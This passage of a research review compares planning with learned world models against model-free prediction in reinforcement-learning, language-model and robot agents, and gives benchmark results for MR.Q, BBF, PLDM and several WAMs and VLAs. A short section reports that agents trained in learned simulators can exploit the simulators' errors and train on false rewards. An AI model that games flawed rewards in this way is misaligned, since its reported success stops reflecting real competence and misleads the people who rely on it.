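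The table gives average scores on simulated robots. Gym scores are multiples of the score of TD3, an older model-free method, and Control Suite scores are out of 1,000. The last column shows how much MR.Q's score changed when the researchers removed the prediction loss and trained the codes together with the value function.

| Benchmark | MR.Q | TD-MPC2 | DreamerV3 | Change in MR.Q without prediction |
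|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym, 1 million steps | 1.46 | 1.04 | 0.76 | −0.56 |
| Control Suite from physical measurements, 500,000 steps | 835 | 783 | 530 | about −190 |
| Control Suite from images, 500,000 steps | 602 | 492 | 463 | about −70 |

DreamerV3 scored at most 22 on the seven dog and humanoid tasks with physical measurements as input, while MR.Q scored between 200 and 967. DreamerV3 did better overall on 57 Atari games, using 40 times as many parameters as MR.Q. MR.Q also trained and ran substantially faster than both model-based agents. TD7, a model-free method that also learns features by predicting future states, had the best Gym score, 1.57.

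Prediction accounts for much of MR.Q's success, since without its prediction loss it would fall below TD-MPC2 on Gym and on the Control Suite when given physical measurements, though not when given images. The evidence about planning is weaker, because the three agents differ in many other ways and the comparison did not include TD-MPC2 without its planner. Fujimoto and colleagues used the other agents' recommended settings but designed MR.Q to do well across these benchmarks. They conclude that planning may be unnecessary for common benchmarks, and that researchers may need harder problems, such as Go, to see its benefit reliably.

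### Two hours of Atari

SimPLe and the adjusted Rainbow each had about two hours of play per game. The same limit defines the Atari 100k benchmark, which *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) describes as a critical test of data-efficient learning. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero, a version of MuZero that also learns to predict its own next hidden state. Its mean score was 190% of human performance and its median was 116%, making it the first agent to beat human players on both measures with so little data. DQN, an early model-free agent, used 500 times as much data to reach a mean of 220% and a median of 96%.

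*Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023) presents BBF, a model-free agent that does not use search. It beat the human score in 12 of the 26 games, compared with 14 for EfficientZero. BBF was ahead in Assault (2,099 to 1,263) and Boxing (86 to 53), but far behind in Asterix (3,946 to 25,558). BBF's scores are more reliable because they are averages over 50 runs per game, while EfficientZero's are averages over only three. A learner can therefore come close to EfficientZero's results on this benchmark without search.

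BBF also learns to predict the codes of future states, which helps it develop useful features early in training, according to *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026). But a 2024 overview, *Reinforcement Learning*, ranks this prediction loss sixth in importance among BBF's ingredients. The larger network ranks first, followed by more updates per observation and periodic resets of some of the network's weights.

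Later results don't clearly favour either approach. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) reports a large lead over DreamerV3 with 50,000 to 200,000 interactions, so search can still help when data are scarce. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports a score of 110% with a single model for all the games, and 114% for its own rerun of STORM, an earlier world-model agent. Both scores are well below EfficientZero's mean, though using a single model for many games is harder.

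The agent in *NASDAQ* (2026) combines Q-learning with predictions of the environment's dynamics. It beat DreamerV3 in Alien and Asterix but scored only 4,880 in BattleZone, where DreamerV3 scored 20,300. In Assault it scored 676, about a third of BBF's score.

### Planning from recordings without rewards

Atari 100k tests agents on the games they trained on. *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when the task or the environment changes. Its 23 datasets contain no rewards and show a point moving through two rooms joined by a door or through mazes with different layouts. The datasets vary in size and quality, and the agents are tested on reaching goals they were not given during training.

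The model-based agent PLDM learns to encode an image of the environment and to predict the next encoding from the current one and an action. To reach a goal, it encodes an image of the goal and searches for actions whose predicted encodings come close to the goal's. It replans as it moves and uses no learned value function or policy.

The researchers compared PLDM with five model-free methods. Four are goal-conditioned policies. The fifth, HILP, learns to encode states so that the distance between two codes reflects the number of steps between the states. It also learns a policy that can move in any direction through the space of codes. The table shows how often each method reached a goal in the other room after training on three million transitions.

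| Training data | PLDM | HILP | Goal-conditioned policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good coverage of both rooms | 80% | 100% | 86–96% |
| No recorded trip through the door | 34% | 100% | 8–26% |

With plentiful, good data, every model-free method beat the planner, PLDM. Sobal and colleagues suggest this is because PLDM learns only how the point moves, so it benefits less from recordings of good routes. HILP, one of the model-free methods, still succeeded every time when no recording passed through the door, so an agent can combine separate experiences into a new route without planning.

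PLDM did best when data were scarce, reaching almost half the goals after a few thousand transitions. It also worked with recordings of only 16 steps, although the longest routes take about 90, and with recordings of random movement. The goal-conditioned policies did badly in both cases. Their training pairs each state with a goal from the same recording, so they rarely train on distant goals. HILP did well with both kinds of recording but needed more data than the other methods.

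The planner also adapted better to a new task. Sobal and colleagues tested trained agents on avoiding a pursuer instead of reaching a goal. The only change PLDM needed was to maximise the distance between codes instead of minimising it. It escaped more often than HILP, which reversed its direction of movement. The goal-conditioned policies couldn't be used for this task because they take only a destination as input.

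PLDM's clearest advantage was in new mazes, where it reliably reached goals after training on as few as five layouts. The other methods failed more often as the new layouts differed more from the training layouts. All six methods reached at least 97% of goals when they trained and tested on one fixed maze, so the model-free methods could learn to navigate a maze but not to transfer that skill to new ones.

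A likely reason is that walls stop the point the same way in every maze, while the best direction at a junction depends on the whole layout. Some of the advantage may also come from the network's design, because PLDM's maze predictor was a convolutional network, which applies the same rule everywhere in the picture.

Hamrick and colleagues found much smaller gains in new mazes, even with a perfect simulator. Their search relied on values and a policy learned in the old mazes, whereas PLDM only needs its codes and predictions to work in new mazes. This probably explains part of the difference, though the tasks also differ, since the Pac-Man agent must deal with moving ghosts.

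PLDM's flexibility requires much more computation. A 200-step episode took 13.4 seconds, compared with 0.12 seconds for one of the goal-conditioned policies. The environments were also simple and had no randomness, and Sobal and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not carry over to physical robots.

### Which side a predictive loss supports

MR.Q and BBF are trained to predict, but they are model-free in the usual sense because they don't use predicted transitions to choose actions or as training data. MR.Q's results therefore support part of the training claim, that agents perform better when engineers explicitly train a model, but they don't show that an agent should also plan with the model. BBF gives weaker support because prediction contributes less to its performance than several ordinary improvements to model-free learning.

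It is less clear whether MR.Q uses a model when it acts. Its value network evaluates each action from a code, and a linear layer can predict the next state's code from that same code. MR.Q's choices could therefore depend on information about each action's effect one step later. Researchers could test this by altering the part of the code that carries the prediction and checking whether the agent's choices change accordingly.

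The prediction loss also provides little evidence about how accurate a model needs to be. MR.Q predicts its own learned codes, which can omit details of the environment that don't affect rewards or later codes. An observer therefore may not be able to recover the full transition function from the codes, even when prediction error is low.

An engineer's choice between planning and prediction without planning depends on whether the task will change. MR.Q learns values for one reward, so a new reward requires new values even if the codes are still useful. PLDM can plan for a new objective as soon as someone specifies it, but it needs far more computation per move. Planning is therefore more useful for an agent that will face new goals or layouts with little time to retrain. If the task is fixed, prediction without planning is the better choice because it takes less computation.

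## Language-model and robot agents given a learned simulator

MR.Q, MuZero and DreamerV3 each learned about an environment only from experience in it. Language-model agents start from a network already trained on a vast amount of text, which describes many actions and their results. Zhu explains that learning to predict the next word can teach a network about consequences or about choosing actions, depending on the passage. The network can learn a consequence from "He turned the key and the door opened" and an action from "To open the door, turn the key." Many robot controllers also start from a pretrained network. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is pretrained on images and text, and engineers then train it to turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements.

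Researchers disagree about whether such agents also need an explicit world model. Yann LeCun argued in a 2022 position paper that machines need a learned world model to plan, and he later worked on V-JEPA 2, a video model that Meta's researchers used to plan robot movements. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* recommends building robot controllers on video models, which have already learned how scenes tend to change. NVIDIA develops such models. The opposing view is that a policy trained on enough varied data will learn whatever dynamics it needs. In *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report the main argument for this view, that large robot policies may already model the world implicitly.

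### Four ways to add a model

Engineers can combine a pretrained agent with a world model in four ways:

- The agent consults a simulator before it acts. In the pattern that *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) calls propose, simulate and score, the agent suggests several actions, the simulator predicts the result of each, and a scoring rule picks one.
- The agent itself trains to predict the results of its actions, and then acts without consulting anything.
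- The agent practises inside a simulator, as Dreamer 4 does in Minecraft.
- A single network predicts both actions and future observations. In robotics, such a network is called a world-action model (WAM) if it starts from a video generator.

The last arrangement relies on an identity. If h is the history so far, a the next action and o the next observation, then

P(a,o|h) = P(a|h) × P(o|h,a) = P(o|h) × P(a|h,o)

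The first product is a policy multiplied by a world model, and the second is a video predictor multiplied by an inverse model, which infers the action from its result. Suppose a robot pushes a door in 80% of its recordings and pulls it in the other 20%, and the door opens after 90% of pushes but never after a pull. The door then opens in 72% of the recordings, always after a push, so a network that first predicts an open door and then infers the action will push.

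A single network can be trained on both factors of the first product. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) describes WorldVLA, which learns from some examples to predict actions from images and an instruction, and from others to predict the next image from the current image and an action.

### Learning to predict the results of actions

*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether prediction helps language-model agents. The researchers started with expert demonstrations of tasks such as online shopping and household chores in a text-based simulator. For each situation the expert had faced, the language model proposed several alternatives to the expert's action, and the researchers carried these out and recorded the results. For example, entering an invalid date in a booking form might produce an error message. They trained the model first to predict these results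 and then to imitate the expert. A baseline model trained for the same total number of steps, but only to imitate the expert.

The experiment covered eight benchmarks and three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Prediction raised the score in all 24 combinations of model and benchmark, by 0.9 to 18.4 points. The largest gain was in WebShop, a simulated online shop, where the smallest model's success rate rose from 41.8% to 60.2%. On household tasks unlike those in training, the 8-billion-parameter model improved from 63.3% to 78.1%. The advantage remained after further reinforcement learning, which the researchers tried on three benchmarks.

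Some of the benefit may come from having information about results, whether or not the agent learns by predicting them. In a second method, the model used the recorded results to write explanations of why the expert's action was better, then trained on those explanations instead of predicting the results. This did better than prediction in 13 of the 24 combinations and equally well in two. A third method gave the model no results, only the information that the expert's actions were preferable to its own. It improved on imitation by about half as much as prediction did in the two environments tested, though its training was unstable.

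None of these comparisons shows whether the predictions have to be correct. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a related method that uses reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model to predict the next observation. One agent received a higher reward the closer its prediction was to the true result of its action. A second was scored the same way against real observations from unrelated moments, and a third agent's reward depended on a coin flip. All three were then tested on household tasks, with and without a list of permitted actions at each step.

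| Reward during training | Correct predictions | Success with list | Success without list |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such training | 45.8% | 11.5% | 0.02% |
| Match with the true result | 57.0% | 37.3% | 9.0% |
| Match with an unrelated result | 27.3% | 34.6% | 14.5% |
| Coin flip | 52.8% | 30.4% | 14.3% |

With the list, training on unrelated results produced about nine tenths of the improvement from training on true results, and training on coin flips produced almost three quarters. The gap between true and unrelated results is 2.7 points, compared with a reported spread of 2.1 points across three runs of the original method. Without the list, the agent trained on true results did worst of the three. True results also helped little in a second environment, but no agent there succeeded more than 1.7% of the time.

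The trained agents may have improved mainly by making fewer basic mistakes. Before training, 63% of the model's steps with the list produced no valid action, and it repeated itself in a quarter of its steps. Training with any of the three kinds of reward cut invalid steps to between 14% and 20% and repetition to about 3% or less. Che and colleagues also found that the trained agents compared alternative actions more often.

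This explanation fits the results of Zhang and colleagues less well. Their baseline had already learned from the expert how to produce valid actions, and the version built on the same 7-billion-parameter model succeeded at 78.1% of household tasks. Adding prediction raised that to 82.8%. But they did not train any baseline on false results, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on accurate predictions. In a Rubik's cube study that Che and colleagues cite, models that represented the cube's state more accurately gained more from later reinforcement learning, which suggests that accuracy can matter.

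### Agents that can consult a simulator

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, eliminated model error by giving agents an exact copy of their environment. The agents were nine models that can read images and text, and they attempted four kinds of task, including Sokoban and crossing a frozen lake without falling through. At every step, an agent could make a real move or try one in the copy.

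Access to this perfect simulator lowered the average success rate of six models, left one unchanged and raised two by one or two percentage points. Llama 4 Maverick used the simulator in nearly every episode, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. GPT-5 used it in about a fifth of episodes. Its success rate on the frozen lake task rose from 77% to 89%, but its overall average barely changed. Requiring agents to simulate before acting lowered performance further. Agents often planned again after each simulation without making progress.

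The design may exaggerate the harm. In the published procedure, simulated and real moves both count toward the agent's step limit, so the more an agent simulates, the fewer real moves it has left. The agents also ran on models from 2025 or earlier, none of which were trained to use a simulator in this way. The results show that an accurate world model is not enough if the agent doesn't consult it at the right times or use its predictions well.

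Some agents follow a fixed procedure of proposing actions, simulating their outcomes and scoring the results. WMA, a web-browsing agent from 2024, uses a language model to describe how each proposed action would change the page and a second model to score the outcome. According to *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), WMA's developers found that scoring predicted outcomes worked better than scoring the actions alone.

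Comparing more actions doesn't always help when the simulator makes errors. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tested language models as simulators of a strategy game with several players. Choosing among simulated actions helped mainly when all players' moves were known. When the other players' moves were unknown, the predicted gain kept growing as the agent considered more actions, but the real gain did not.

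As with overestimated Q-values, this can happen even if the errors are zero on average, because the agent tends to pick a plan that the simulator overrates. Suppose ten plans are equally good and the errors in their predicted scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point. The plan that looks best will, on average, seem about 1.5 points better than it is. With 100 plans, the overestimate is about 2.5 points.

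### Practising in an artificial world

An agent that trains inside a simulator can also learn to exploit the simulator's errors. Developers increasingly use language models to simulate websites and other software, because building real practice environments is expensive. *EnvSimBench* (2026) warns that if the simulated responses are wrong, the agent trains on false rewards. It also reports that researchers had not systematically measured how faithful these simulators are.

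However, a practice world can be false in most respects and still be useful. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) describes search agents that train in fictional worlds, which a program generates from fixed rules without a language model. Nothing the agents read there is true, but they still got better at searching for real information, presumably because finding a document and combining facts from several sources work the same way in both worlds. Agents that trained on real Wikipedia articles did better on questions about Wikipedia. The fictional worlds aren't learned models, so this is evidence about how accurate a simulator has to be, not about whether a simulator can be learned.

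### Video models as simulators for robots

*World-in-World* (2025) had agents in four simulated environments use video models to predict the results of possible actions, and measured how often the agents completed their tasks. Success depended more on whether the predicted video followed the action the agent was considering than on how realistic it looked, which is how developers usually judge video generators. Further training on recordings of actions and their results helped more than switching to a better video generator. Agents also did better when they spent more computation on prediction.

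*WorldArena* (2026) found a similar mismatch. The commercial generators Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 had the highest scores for visual quality but showed only limited gains on robot-specific measures. Both results fit the theory of value equivalence, in which a model can be wrong about anything that doesn't affect the value of a decision. A realistic video doesn't help a robot plan if it shows the gripper reaching a cup that the real gripper would miss.

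*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a model that predicts compressed codes instead of pixels. Its developers first trained it on more than a million hours of internet video with no record of actions, then used less than 62 hours of robot video to train a version that predicts the effects of a robot's actions. Robot arms in two laboratories used this version to plan towards an image of the goal, and they picked up and placed objects without further training. This is good evidence that a robot can plan with a learned model even when little of the training video comes from robots. It doesn't show that explicit planning is necessary, since a policy might learn the same tasks without it.

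A more direct test would remove the simulator and keep the rest of the agent. *World Action Planner* (2026) uses a baseline with the same language-model agent, prompts for proposing actions and robot controller, but without simulation of the proposed actions before they are executed. The baseline also received warnings about common mistakes. The developers attribute their method's advantage to the simulator together with the search for better actions. The baseline lacks both, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

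### World-action models against direct policies

*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* reports that the WAM DreamZero generalised more than twice as well as leading VLAs to new tasks and environments on real robots. DreamZero's developers ran this comparison themselves, and independent benchmarks give a less clear result.

Many of the comparisons use the benchmark from *LIBERO-Plus*, in which a simulated arm attempts familiar tasks after the experimenters change something, such as the lighting, the camera position or the wording of the instruction. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenWAM*, collected scores for many models and added results for their own model, OpenWAM-α. The table shows success rates for some of these models. The fourth and fifth columns cover two of the seven kinds of change.

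| Model | Type | Pretrained on robot data | Camera moved | Image noise | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarVLA | VLA | no | 52.5% | 73.0% | 74.1% |
| Fast-WAM | WAM | no | 16.4% | 37.7% | 51.5% |
| Cosmos-Policy | WAM | no | 75.8% | 92.7% | 82.2% |
| ImageWAM | WAM | no | 80.8% | 93.8% | 83.1% |
| OpenWAM-α | WAM | yes | 33.8% | 39.8% | 69.2% |
| π0.5 | VLA | yes | 78.4% | 89.0% | 84.4% |
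| Qwen-RobotManip | VLA | yes | 87.2% | 97.7% | 89.0% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that WAMs fit familiar conditions better and VLAs generalise better to unfamiliar ones. They rely partly on a comparison of StarVLA with Fast-WAM, which they call the cleanest available because neither model was pretrained on robot data. But ImageWAM and Cosmos-Policy weren't pretrained on robot data either, and both beat StarVLA under unfamiliar conditions, so the result depends on which WAM is compared with StarVLA.

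The scores better fit the narrower conclusion that pretraining on video can partly replace pretraining on robot data. Cosmos-Policy trained on no robot data except recordings of the tasks themselves, yet it came within about two points of π0.5, which had also trained on large and varied robot data sets. Zhang and colleagues at Huawei similarly found that VLAs could match the robustness of WAMs but typically needed more varied training data. The WAMs took at least 4.8 times as long as π0.5 for each prediction.

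What a WAM predicts also seems to matter. Fast-WAM and OpenWAM-α predict several future frames in detail, and both do badly when the camera moves or the image is noisy. ImageWAM predicts a single future frame. Wang and colleagues suggest that errors build up over several frames, but the models also differ in other ways, and no one has isolated this cause. OpenWAM-α's developers tested it on a real single-arm robot without these disturbances, and it completed 99 of 120 attempts, compared with 66 for π0.5.

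It is also unclear whether a WAM needs to predict the future when it acts. According to *MV-WAM* (2026), experiments with Fast-WAM showed that the main benefit of prediction comes from the features a network learns during training, much as in MR.Q. But in controlled experiments on WAM design, Wang and colleagues got the best results when the part of the network that chooses actions could read the predicted video, and when the network generated actions and video together. They also found that pretraining changes which flow of information works best, so both results may be right for models trained in different ways.

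*Beyond Task Success* (2026) found more internal features related to future events in WAMs than in VLAs. WAMs also often made more progress with the target object and disturbed other objects less. The researchers describe this evidence as associative, so it doesn't show that the predictions guide a robot's movements.
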